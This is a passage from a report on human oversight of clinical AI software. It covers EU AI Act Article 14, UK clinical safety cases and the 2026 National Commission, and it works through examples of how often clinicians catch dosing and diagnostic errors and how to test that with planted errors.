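|---|---|---|
| (a) Limitations | The instructions list the nodules that the software tends to miss | Radiologists using the software still find those nodules |
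| (b) Automation bias | The training course explains it | Radiologists reject most wrong marks in a test |
| (c) Interpretation | The screen explains the score | Radiologists can judge what a score of 80 means for a patient |
| (d) Override | Radiologists can dismiss any mark | They dismiss wrong marks and keep correct ones at normal working speed |
| (e) Stopping | An administrator can switch the software off | In a drill, staff notice a faulty update and switch it off quickly |

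The wording of Article 14 gives some support to the weaker reading, since it requires that people "can" oversee the system and that the developer has "enabled" them to do certain things. *Human Oversight*, an engineering guide, accordingly describes duties to make the system observable and to keep the overseer informed. The weaker reading is also arguably fairer, because the developer doesn't choose the hospital's radiologists or set their workload, so it can't guarantee that they will catch the system's mistakes.

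The stronger reading relies on the word "effectively", which would add nothing if a dismiss button were enough. This reading also fits the stated aim of minimising risk and Article 9's rule that testing must ensure compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a Commission-hosted forum, argues that an approval step does not by itself demonstrate effective oversight. It says organisations should be able to show what the clinician saw at the time, including the confidence score and the model version. Such records would help to investigate a mistake, but like override logs, they can't show on their own what share of errors clinicians catch.

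Some critics think Article 14 is misguided under either reading. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, another forum post, objects that the law relies on human oversight without evidence that it works. This objection is too sweeping, since the physicians using CORA caught some of its errors. But their review added more errors than it removed, so it is fair to ask for evidence that oversight works for each product.

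*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised an early draft for putting little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. The final Act is better on who the overseers should be, but it still doesn't describe what a good review involves.

No court has settled the question for medical devices, because the duties don't apply to them yet. The most sensible reading is probably that a developer must show that suitable clinicians, working in realistic conditions, catch enough of the system's errors for oversight to reduce harm, but need not guarantee the same result at every hospital. Article 26 covers the hospital's own duties when it uses the system.

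The error formula gives a natural minimum for "enough". If the lung software is wrong on 4% of X-rays and radiologists wrongly override 1% of its correct results, they must catch 24% of its errors (0.01 × 0.96 ÷ 0.04) to break even. Oversight that catches fewer would be hard to call effective. The real minimum should be higher for missed cancers than for false alarms.

### The argument over duplicated rules

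Device makers and many regulatory specialists want fewer overlapping rules. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that experts at a conference in Barcelona called for a more streamlined framework for AI in European healthcare products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the AI Act for placing excessive demands on high-risk systems and argues that the Omnibus delays the problem without solving it.

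The complaint about duplication has some force, since both laws require risk management, technical documentation, a quality system and monitoring after sale. A company that has tested whether radiologists understand its scores shouldn't have to do it again because clause (c) of Article 14 requires something similar. Small companies feel the cost most, and money spent on a second set of documents can't pay for a better study. Delay can also harm patients if the software would have found cancers that radiologists miss.

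But most of this duplication is in the paperwork, and the joint guidance already lets companies use one file for both laws. The Omnibus goes further by calling for standards that cover the AI Act and product law together. Parliament and the Council argue in the Omnibus preamble that the AI Act complements product law by addressing risks specific to AI.

They are largely right about oversight. Device law has no equivalent of the AI Act's clause on automation bias or of the hospital's duty to give overseers authority and support. A radiologist with too little time to check the software could use that duty to demand more time, which would benefit her patients. Moving medical devices to Section B would remove these provisions along with the ones that duplicate device law, unless lawmakers wrote the oversight provisions into device law.

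The TÜV-Verband, which represents testing companies, also warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against using the device reform to take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members earn money from testing, so they have an interest in keeping the requirements. Still, the association suggests a sensible compromise of giving less testing and lower fees to manufacturers with a proven record of quality, instead of lowering the requirements for everyone. A company could earn that treatment partly by showing that clinicians catch its software's mistakes.

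## UK clinical safety cases and the 2026 National Commission

In England, the company that makes clinical software and the hospital that uses it must each identify how the software could harm patients and record what they are doing about it. Developers follow the NHS standard DCB0129, and deploying organisations follow DCB0160. The main document under both is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given place. A hospital can count a clinician's review as one of its safety measures, but must then state how far the review reduces the risk.

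UK device regulation is also about to change. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of an independent commission on healthcare AI, and several of them concern the people who use the technology.

### What the two standards require

The standards date from 2009. The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, came out in 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The standards cover health IT, including patient records and decision support, and since 2018 they have also covered medical devices.

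This wide scope matters for AI tools that fall outside device law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, recently confirmed that software is not a device if it only transcribes or summarises consultations, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the agency told users to think carefully about safe deployment. If such a tool turns "15 mg" into "50 mg" in a letter, the hospital's safety case may be the only place where anyone considered that danger in advance.

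Safety documents under DCB0129 have a standard set of parts, which appear in PRSB's *Core Information Standard*, from the body that writes standards for care records:

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Clinical risk management plan | Sets out how the organisation will find and judge risks |
| Hazard log | Lists each way the software could contribute to harm, with its risk and controls |
| Clinical safety case | Argues from the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
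| Clinical risk management file | Keeps all of this together with the supporting evidence |

Each organisation must also have a clinical safety officer, who reviews the risks and signs off the software before patients are exposed to it. The officer must be a registered health or care professional, such as a nurse or doctor. That background helps in judging whether a dose is dangerous, but it is less help in estimating how many tired colleagues would notice the error, which takes some knowledge of how to test people's performance.

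The hospital repeats the safety assessment under DCB0160 because the same software can be safer in one place than another. A dosing tool is less risky where a pharmacist checks every order than in a small clinic with no pharmacist.

The law only requires health and care bodies to "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, although NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is "legally required". Parliament changed the duty in the underlying law to "must comply" in July 2025 and extended it to IT suppliers in February 2026. NHS England expects to use those powers when it revises the standards.

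The standards are under revision. In 2025 NHS England held 11 focus groups with developers, care providers and safety officers, who all wanted the standards to stay mandatory. They considered AI a serious gap in the standards and thought enforcement was too weak. A public consultation followed, and NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* gives the closing date as September 11, 2026. Only one of the consultation's 41 questions is specifically about AI, and it asks whether the guidance should extend to it.

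### Scoring a hazard

For each hazard, the log records the cause, the possible harm, the initial risk, the controls and the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the controls in place. The risk score combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is.

The score then determines whether more work is required. Concentric's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, which the company offers to hospitals that use its patient consent software, treats low risks as acceptable and medium risks as tolerable, with neither needing further work "at this time". A hospital that moves a hazard from high to medium by listing a control can therefore stop there, so it is important that the control works.

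### A wrong dose of a blood thinner

Suppose a hospital uses software that recommends doses of an injected blood thinner 10,000 times a year. The kidneys clear the drug from the body, so patients with failing kidneys need less of it. In 1% of cases the software relies on an out-of-date kidney test and recommends too much. Of the patients who get the excessive dose, 5% have a serious bleed because of it. All the figures in this example are invented. Without any controls, the hospital should expect:

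10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 serious bleeds a year

The hospital scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A likelihood of 1 means less than once in ten years, 2 means less than once a year, and 3 means between once a year and once a month. Scores of 10 or more need further controls, scores from 5 to 9 are tolerable, and lower ones are acceptable. The entry in the hazard log might read:

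| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Software recommends too high a dose |
| Cause | It uses an out-of-date kidney test |
| Harm | Serious bleeding |
| Initial risk | Severity 4 × likelihood 3 = 12 (needs further controls) |
| Control | Clinician reviews output |
| Residual risk | Severity 4 × likelihood 2 = 8 (tolerable) |

This looks reasonable enough for a safety officer to sign, but changing the likelihood from 3 to 2 means claiming that fewer than one patient a year will bleed. For that to be true, 5 × (1 − *c*) must be less than 1, where *c* is the prescribers' catch rate. The hospital is therefore claiming, perhaps without noticing, that its prescribers' catch rate is above 80%.

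| Catch rate | Serious bleeds a year | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 8 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 12 |
| 34% | 3.3 | 12 |

The physicians using CORA, the dermatology system, had a catch rate of 34%. Checking a dose may well be easier, but it is not safe to assume a catch rate of 80%.

Evidence for the lower score would have to come from prescribers. The hospital could give them realistic orders to approve at their normal speed, with wrong doses caused by this fault scattered among correct ones. If they rejected 90 wrong doses out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would be about 83% to 94%, which supports the claim. If they rejected 45 out of 50, the interval would be about 79% to 96%, which falls just short of supporting it. The sample should include many prescribers, some of them junior doctors on night shifts. Once the software is in use, the hospital could compare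 the doses patients received with their latest kidney tests to find errors that nobody caught.

Review can also cause harm, so it arguably needs its own entry in the log. If prescribers wrongly change just 0.5% of the 9,900 correct doses, they create about 50 new errors a year. Some of the changed doses will be too low, and those patients may get blood clots.

A better control might be for the software to refuse to recommend a dose when the kidney test is more than 48 hours old. If that stopped 90 of the 100 wrong recommendations, the hospital would expect 0.5 bleeds a year even if prescribers caught none of the other 10. The developer could use an ordinary software test to show that the control works. Some patients would have to wait for a blood test or have a doctor calculate the dose by hand, but the safety argument would no longer depend on how alert people are.

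### Double counting and divided evidence

*Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6*, by Safehand, a consultancy that runs more than 25 courses a year on the standards, reports that people interpret "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in the NHS hazard log template differently, which can also lead to subtler scoring mistakes. For example, one person might score the initial risk as if nobody checked the dose, while another might assume the usual check because a prescriber always signs the order.

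The second approach makes it easy to count clinician review twice. With an assumed catch rate of 90%, the initial risk would be 0.5 bleeds a year instead of 5. If the hospital then lists clinician review as a new control and takes off another 90%, the risk drops to 0.05 and the score to 4, which is acceptable, even though the prescribers haven't done anything differently.

Dividing the work between two organisations creates another gap, because the developer may assume that the hospital will test whether its prescribers catch errors, while the hospital assumes that the developer already has. A developer can list review as a control in its own log and leave the hospital to provide it, and Concentric's template has a section for such local controls. Passing a control on is sensible when the other organisation is better placed to provide it. Sometimes more than two organisations are involved.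 PRSB's *Nursing Care Needs Standard Clinical Safety Case Report* (2023) covers a standard for nursing records, not a product, so it proposes controls for the suppliers who will build software to that standard.

### Why testing the model is not enough

Researchers at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy have long worked on safety arguments of this kind. *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* (Habli, Sujan and Lawton, 2024) describes a hypothetical company selling software that recognises deteriorating patients to a hospital. The product has regulatory approval, existing customers and published results that match or exceed clinicians' performance. Clinicians will still make the final decision, so the hospital seemingly has no grounds to refuse.

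They argue that it should at least ask more questions, because good performance is necessary for safe use but not sufficient. One reason is that averages can hide the patients at greatest risk. In the dosing example, the software is right 99% of the time. But if all 100 wrong recommendations were for a group of 500 patients whose kidney function had recently worsened, one in five of them would be at risk of an overdose.

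The software may also improve a step that wasn't the problem. Warning systems already identify many deteriorating patients, but often nobody escalates their treatment. Habli and colleagues make a similar point about emergency calls. Call handlers miss more than a quarter of cardiac arrests, and AI systems may detect them very accurately in old recordings, but these systems haven't been shown to improve the handling of real calls. A model's performance can also decline as patients change, so a sound safety case may become unsound within a year.

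How clinicians check software recommendations is relevant to a hazard log. NHS guidance says that a human must take the final decision, so many companies add a clinician at the end as a "bolt-on". That clinician can either check everything properly, which means redoing much of the work, or trust the software. If calculating a dose by hand takes three minutes and accepting a recommendation takes 30 seconds, the software saves a hospital 417 hours a year over 10,000 doses. If a proper check takes another two minutes, it saves 83 hours. A hospital that promises its finance director the 417 hours and its safety officer that clinicians will catch more than 80% of errors needs evidence that they can catch that many in 30 seconds.

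One alternative they discuss is "decision referral", in which the AI decides the cases where it is highly certain, with no human recheck, and clinicians handle the rest as usual. The safety argument then depends on the model's accuracy within clear limits, much as it did for the autonomous eye test. They admit that this would save less work than it seems to, because the AI would take the easiest cases.

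The paper makes its argument without an experiment and doesn't estimate how often clinicians miss errors. It also received funding from the MPS Foundation, which has links to an organisation that defends doctors. Its reasoning still holds up well, with one qualification. If the dosing software were wrong in fewer than 0.2% of cases, the hospital would expect less than one bleed a year even without review. Testing could then provide most of the support for the safety case, if the hospital confirmed the error rate on its own patients and kept checking it.

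### BS 30440

A safety officer who wants evidence from a developer has to know what to ask for. The British standard BS 30440 is meant for this purpose, and Habli and colleagues describe it as an auditable validation framework for healthcare AI. The idea is good, though Sujan isn't a neutral judge of it because he co-wrote an overview of the standard.

The NHS standards set out how organisations should manage risk. BS 30440 adds a common basis for checking whether a developer has properly validated its AI product. A hospital could ask for an audit against the standard and use the results in its own safety case, which is much easier than writing its own questions for every vendor. The audit would be good evidence for the 1% error rate in the dosing example but weaker evidence for the 80% catch rate, which also depends on the hospital's prescribers and how busy they are.

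### What the Commission heard

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. Alastair Denniston, a hospital consultant, chaired it, and Henrietta Hughes, a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, was deputy chair. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that the Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people.

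The National Commission's call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. HTN later noted that 61% considered the requirements for clinical evidence insufficient and 65% wanted more post-market surveillance. These figures show widespread dissatisfaction among people who follow the subject, but they don't represent clinicians or the public as a whole, because people who answer a call for evidence usually want something to change.

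The Health Foundation, a charity, and the polling company Ipsos also ran workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants put accuracy first and saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. These priorities conflict somewhat, because rare errors are harder for people to catch. Public support is a good reason to keep a clinician involved, but it does not show that the clinician will catch mistakes.

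### The main recommendations on people and hospitals

In its report of September 10, 2026, the Commission concluded that regulators should rely less on a single assessment before sale and monitor products for as long as they are in use. It also wants changes to how devices enter the market. Many companies currently classify their own AI products as Class I, the lowest-risk class, and the Commission thinks some of these may need more than self-registration.

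The National Commission's recommendation on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, bears most directly on oversight. The Commission wants the MHRA to give manufacturers guidance on considering human factors during development, design and testing, according to HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). HSSIB, which investigates patient safety problems in England, strongly welcomed the recommendation.

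The maker of the dosing software could apply such guidance in three steps. During development, it could watch prescribers at work and find that they rarely look at the date of a kidney test. It could then display the date beside the dose, and test the new screen with wrong recommendations to count how many of them prescribers reject. The value of the guidance will depend largely on whether it calls for that test, because a company could do the first two steps conscientiously and still not know the catch rate.

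Another group of recommendations would divide responsibility among manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. HTN quotes the Commission's aim that frontline staff should not be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Under these recommendations, contracts between manufacturers and providers would set out each party's risk controls and regulatory commitments. The dosing company might promise to block recommendations based on old tests, and the hospital might promise to send new results to the software within an hour.

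A contract that clearly allocates responsibility would be a clear improvement on each side assuming that the other has dealt with a risk, but it can still be unfair. A clause stating that "a qualified clinician shall review every output" makes the clinician responsible for a job she still can't do if she has 30 seconds per patient. The contract should also specify how the two organisations know that the review works.

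The Commission wants health departments to develop an AI readiness toolbox for particular medical products. Hospitals would use it to assess themselves, share their risk controls, and consult a repository of other hospitals' practice. The repository might be the most valuable part, because ten hospitals could each test ten wrong doses and pool the results, while few would test 100 on their own.

But self-assessment is easier to pass than an outside inspection, and a hospital without anyone who understands AI may not recognise what it lacks. Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, said the "real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI at the scale now needed. According to MHRA's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Commission's members had also considered a stricter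 approach of accrediting providers with high levels of readiness, which could then use new AI systems earlier.

### L-plates for new models

The Commission recommends a similar approach in staged authorisation, which it compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. The MHRA would let hospitals that can demonstrate readiness use a promising new model under close supervision and tight limits while its developer gathered evidence for fuller authorisation.

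This could be good for patients, who would get useful software sooner, and for regulators, who would see how it performs in real care. But as in Utah's prescription pilot, results from the supervised stage, when a senior doctor rechecks every recommendation, don't show what will happen when the rechecking stops. The Commission's scheme needs an equivalent of the test that learner drivers have to pass before they drive alone.

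The supervised stage also has to be long enough to measure how reliably prescribers catch errors. If the dosing software made 2,000 recommendations during it, about 20 would be wrong. Even if the ordinary prescribers caught 18 of those before the senior doctor looked, the confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 70% to 97%, so the hospital couldn't be sure the rate was at least 80%. Collecting 100 wrong recommendations would take that hospital a year.

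### The government's commitments

On October 6, 2026, the government accepted all 44 recommendations. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives the main dates:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | MHRA issues draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices |
| 2027 | MHRA consults on which AI products are devices and how to classify them |
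| Spring 2027 | Government publishes a full roadmap for all 44 recommendations |

The government also promised to explore staged authorisation and to work on better redress for patients who receive substandard care. The roadmap will be a better guide to what will happen than the acceptance of a recommendation, since it should set out who must do what by when, including for the human factors guidance.

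The draft guidance on changes does not seem to have appeared by early December, although the MHRA has until the end of the month. It matters for oversight because an update can change which errors clinicians have to catch. Suppose that 60 of the dosing software's 100 wrong recommendations are absurdly high and prescribers catch 95% of them. The other 40 are only moderately too high, and prescribers catch 30%. An update then removes 50 of the absurd ones:

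| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 50 |
| Caught by prescribers | 69 | 21.5 |
| Missed by prescribers | 31 | 28.5 |
| Catch rate | 69% | 43% |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had halved the software's errors, but the number reaching patients would fall by only 8%. If the hospital kept using the old catch rate in its safety case, it would expect about 15 missed errors when the actual number would be 28 or 29. Guidance on managing changes should therefore have developers state what kinds of error remain after an update and when a hospital needs to retest its clinicians.

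### The AI Airlock

The MHRA uses its AI Airlock, a supervised programme, to try out new approaches with developers and find where current device rules fit AI badly. A pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* covers the following year, when the agency received 51 applications and worked with seven candidates on three regulatory challenges, including in simulation workshops with experts.

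Seven products are enough to show that a rule is unclear or that a developer can't produce the required evidence, but too few to show how clinicians in general handle AI advice. Experts in a workshop also probably scrutinise a product more closely than a doctor would at the end of a shift.

The third phase will concentrate on post-market monitoring, so it may produce more evidence about ordinary use. The government has funded the programme for another three years. Applications opened on October 6, and the MHRA planned to choose the first participants in November. Developers and hospitals could use this phase to try following up a sample of cases to find out which recommendations were wrong and what the clinician did with each.

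### Who should answer for a missed error

*AI in healthcare*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, says that responses to the Commission revealed significant uncertainty about where liability sits between healthcare providers, developers and regulators. The Professional Standards Authority's *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (2026) describes a workshop held partly in response to professionals' urgent uncertainty over responsibility and oversight.

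The Commission warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame when AI goes wrong, and said they should not be accountable for risks they can't realistically manage. Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal cases, welcomed this but was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. It argues that clearer liability would protect doctors from blame for software errors and encourage developers to design safer products.

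Medical Protection has an interest in moving costs away from its members, but its argument about incentives is sound. Blocking doses calculated from old kidney tests might take the developer a week. If the prescriber takes the blame for every overdose, the developer has less reason to do it. Product liability law covers far more than healthcare, so a health commission may not have been the best body to redesign it, but it could have asked the government to do so.

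There is also a good case for holding supervisors responsible for careless reviews. A doctor who agrees to check a dose has made a promise to the patient, and hospitals have little reason to pay for a check that nobody has to do properly. If prescribers could always blame the software, some would probably look less closely. Patients also want clear accountability, according to Hughes, and a patient harmed by an obvious error won't be satisfied to hear that the computer was at fault.

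These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the screen shows in large type that the kidney test is nine days old, and the prescriber has two minutes to read it but clicks "accept" without doing so. She could have managed that risk, so it is fair to hold her responsible. If the software hides the date and she has 40 orders to approve in 20 minutes, the developer and the hospital controlled the risk much more than she did.

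The hard cases are in between, where the information was available but automation bias led a reasonably careful doctor to miss it. Threatening her with a lawsuit won't remove the bias. English negligence law generally compares a doctor with other competent doctors, so testing whether other prescribers catch the same error under similar conditions would be useful evidence. Her failure looks careless if 95 out of 100 catch it, but if 70 miss it, the review was never a reliable control and the hospital should not have counted on it.

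The hazard log could also matter in a case where a doctor missed an error, because it records what the hospital assumed. If the hospital lowered a risk score because it assumed, without testing, that doctors would catch 80% of errors, it would find it harder to put all the blame on the doctor.

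## Methods for evaluating the clinician and the AI together

A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch 80% of a program's errors needs a way to check whether they do. Researchers have developed checklists and risk guides for studying clinicians and software together, which a hospital can combine with its own series of tests.

### DECIDE-AI and early live studies

DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting the first small studies in which an AI system influences the care of real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, call this "live" evaluation. In "shadow mode", by contrast, the software runs without influencing care.

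The checklist came out of two rounds of surveys and a final vote. The 151 experts who took part came from 18 countries and included clinicians, engineers, regulators and patient representatives. Most were European, many of them from the UK. Sixteen of the experts voted on the final wording, and each item needed 80% support. Alastair Denniston, who later chaired the UK's National Commission, was a co-author.

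DECIDE-AI has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Many of the 17 concern the people who use the software:

| Subject | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Users | How they recruited the clinicians, and who those clinicians were |
| Training | How the clinicians learned to use the system before the study |
| Workflow | When clinicians used the system, who made the final decision, and what changed in the care pathway |
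| Agreement | How often clinicians agreed with the system, why they departed from it, and when it changed their minds |
| Errors | How often significant errors occurred, their apparent causes and their possible effects on patients |
| Human factors | How usable the system was, and how clinicians' performance changed with practice |

Agreement and errors are separate items, so a study could report that clinicians agreed with 90% of the recommendations and that 6% of all recommendations were wrong, but not how often clinicians agreed with the wrong ones. Researchers who have both sets of data need only one more table to report the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians disagreed with.

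Vasey and colleagues left out users' trust in the system and the interpretability of its output, because there is no generally accepted way to measure either. This seems a fairly small loss for safety, since a trust score would be hard to interpret without knowing whether clinicians trusted the right recommendations.

DECIDE-AI covers how researchers report a study, not how they run it, so a team that never examined how clinicians' performance changed with practice can comply by stating this and explaining why.

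### Guidelines for other kinds of study

Related guidelines cover the stages before and after the first live studies:

| Guideline | What it covers | What readers learn about clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-AI | Development and testing of a prediction model | Usually nothing |
| STARD-AI | Tests of diagnostic accuracy | Usually nothing |
| DECIDE-AI | First small live studies, whatever their design | Training, workflow, agreement and errors |
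| SPIRIT-AI | The plan for a full trial | How they are supposed to use the output |
| CONSORT-AI | The results of a full trial | What skills they needed and how the output contributed to decisions |

DECIDE-AI also allows researchers to improve the software during an early study if they do so safely and report each change. In a full trial, an unplanned change makes it hard to know which version produced the result. A comparison group is optional because early studies are usually too small to show that one group did better.

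Published studies often omit the items on users. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, scored 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease. On average, the studies reported 85% of the general items but only 30% of the AI-specific items. None reported how users learned the system, how usable it was or what errors occurred.

That result probably exaggerates the problem. Many of the studies appeared before DECIDE-AI did, and the review treated patients' informed consent as the sign that a study was an early clinical evaluation. Judging by their titles, several of the papers tested algorithms on eye scans, so they may have had no clinician users to report on.

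*Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (Gupta, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) avoided the second problem by including only tools that researchers had compared with usual care in a clinical setting. The six studies it found reported a median of 3.5 of the 17 items. None reported whether the AI had made errors, and only two assessed agreement between clinicians and the software. In one study, only a quarter of intensive care physicians said they used the tool regularly, so its results reveal little about the effect of the advice when doctors read it.

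Full trials have similar gaps. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) checked 74 reports against CONSORT-AI. Only 36% fully reported performance errors, and only 23% fully reported the model version. The scoring was strict, because a report counted only if it answered every question under an item. Even so, readers of most of these trials would struggle to tell how clinicians or patients handled wrong output.

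### The 2026 guide to human factors risks

A device assessor needs to know beforehand which problems to look for, while a reporting checklist helps once a study is over. Rebecca Mathias and colleagues published a guide in *NEJM AI* in 2026 that is meant to help assessors with this. Two of its authors, Baptiste Vasey and Peter McCulloch, also worked on DECIDE-AI. *Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology*, a 2024 position paper, had already applied the existing international usability standard to AI. Its authors included staff of several device companies.

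TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) lists the guide's seven risks. Suppose an assessor is examining software that recommends an antibiotic for adults with a urinary infection. The questions below are illustrations, not part of the guide:

| Risk | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood output | Do doctors read a score of 85 as an 85% chance of cure? |
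| Miscalibrated trust | Do they ignore good recommendations because of an early bad one? |
| Automation bias | Do they accept a drug despite a recorded allergy? |
| Deskilling | Can they still choose a drug when the software is down? |
| Technostress | Do the prompts add to the strain of a busy shift? |
| Indication creep | Do they use the software for children? |
| System changes and modes | Do they notice when an update changes the usual drug? |

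The categories overlap, since a doctor who trusts the software too much is also likely to show automation bias. The overlap doesn't matter much if the assessor uses the list to find problems, but it would distort a score made by adding up the seven risks.

Mathias and colleagues designed the guide to fit into existing regulatory documents. For each risk, an assessor could look for evidence in the developer's usability and risk files, and request a test if there is none. For the allergy question, a statement in the manual that doctors must check allergies would be weak evidence, and results from 30 doctors who received such a recommendation would be much better.

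The guide recommends that developers define, before sale, the users, the setting, and how tasks are divided between people and the software. The output should be easy to understand and fit the existing workflow. Users should get training where necessary, and there should be a safe fallback if the system fails. After sale, someone should watch for and correct misuse and over-reliance, and users should hear about changes to the software.

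The recommendations are deliberately general so that they suit many kinds of device. That leaves the assessor to decide how much over-reliance is too much. The guide is also new, and in March 2026 the researchers' next step was still to test it on actual devices.

### Four conditions that a hospital can observe

In a commentary on the conditions in which clinicians work, which Duke Health summarises, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026) argue that hospitals should design oversight into the workplace instead of relying on individual vigilance. They want hospitals to apply their four conditions from the time they buy a system until they retire it.

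A hospital could easily tick off the conditions on a form, but it would learn more by observing them:

| Condition | What the hospital could observe |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Whether doctors can pick out, from ten patients, those for whom the software is unreliable |
| Time to assess its output | How long doctors spend on a recommendation, compared with how long a proper check takes |
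| Authority to challenge it | Whether junior doctors reject as many planted errors as seniors, and what happens when a senior disagrees with them |
| Practical ability to intervene | How long it takes to change the order, including one that has already reached the pharmacy |

Each measure needs some interpretation. A doctor may accept an obvious recommendation in five seconds because she had already decided on the same drug. A junior doctor may miss errors because of inexperience rather than fear of a senior colleague, so the hospital would also have to ask her why.

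Meeting all four conditions would not prove that doctors catch errors, but an unmet condition can explain why they miss them. If doctors catch 40% of errors and spend eight seconds on checks that need a minute, more training is unlikely to solve the problem. Abulibdeh (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Who's really in the loop?* that clinicians' working constraints prevent any meaningful scrutiny of AI output. That may be true of many hospitals, but these measurements can test whether it is.

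### A test sequence for one tool

Suppose the antibiotic software makes 400 recommendations a month at one hospital, and 5% of them are wrong. Two pharmacists with access to the full record decide which ones, based on what anyone could have known at the time. The hospital could test the software in five stages:

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The software's error rate on current patients | How doctors respond to it |
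| Simulation with planted errors | The catch rate and wrong override rate in a test | How doctors behave when they don't expect a test |
| Supervised pilot | Problems with workflow, training and unexpected uses | Rare harms, or behaviour without supervision |
| Controlled comparison | Whether care is better than without the software | Why it is better or worse |
| Monitoring | Whether performance changes over time | What would have happened without the software |

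Most of this order matches a sequence in *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*: silent testing, an early study of users, a randomised trial, and then surveillance. Planted errors are a useful addition because the hospital can measure clinicians' catch rate before any patient depends on it.

During silent running, the hospital learns whether the data arrive on time and how often they are missing. It also learns how many prescribing errors doctors make unaided, which it will need for comparison later.

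This stage can keep a failing model from being launched. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts kidney obstruction in infants. Its AUC dropped from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live data, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the affected side and the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live data.

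*Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that methods for running silent trials vary widely and that no formal guidance exists. An international project called CANAIRI is writing some, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

Errors the software made during silent running are better for the simulation than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. Each doctor could work through 50 orders at normal speed in a training copy of the record system, with five of these errors among them. One might be a recommendation for a drug that works poorly in patients with weak kidneys. Different doctors should see different errors, so that the results cover more than the same five.

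In the supervised pilot, doctors use the software for real patients, and a pharmacist checks every order before the patient receives the drug. Researchers would use DECIDE-AI at this stage. The hospital should record what the doctor ordered before the pharmacist corrected it, because otherwise errors the pharmacist caught will look as if the doctor caught them. Doctors may also check less carefully when they know a pharmacist will look.

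For the controlled comparison, the hospital could join others and randomly assign some clinics to use the software while the rest carry on as before. Randomising whole clinics helps stop doctors applying what they learn from the software to patients in the comparison group. If unsuitable prescriptions dropped from 10% to 7%, a trial would need about 1,350 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more to allow for differences between clinics. If serious harm dropped from 1% to 0.7%, it would need nearly 15,000 in each group, so most hospitals will have to accept prescribing quality as the main outcome.

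Monitoring then continues for as long as the software is in use. Every few months, pharmacists could review a random sample of decisions, and some doctors could repeat the simulation with new errors.

### How many errors a hospital needs to observe

The usual formula for estimating a catch rate *c* to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, gives the number of wrong recommendations to observe:

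*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) ÷ 0.10²

The answer depends on the catch rate itself, which the hospital doesn't know yet:

| True catch rate | Wrong recommendations needed | Total recommendations if 5% are wrong | Total if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96 | 1,920 | 9,600 |
| 70% | 81 | 1,620 | 8,100 |
| 80% | 62 | 1,240 | 6,200 |

About 100 errors is therefore a sensible target. At 400 recommendations a month, the hospital would wait nearly five months for 96 errors to occur naturally if 5% of recommendations were wrong, and two years if 1% were. Planting errors is much faster, especially when the software is accurate.

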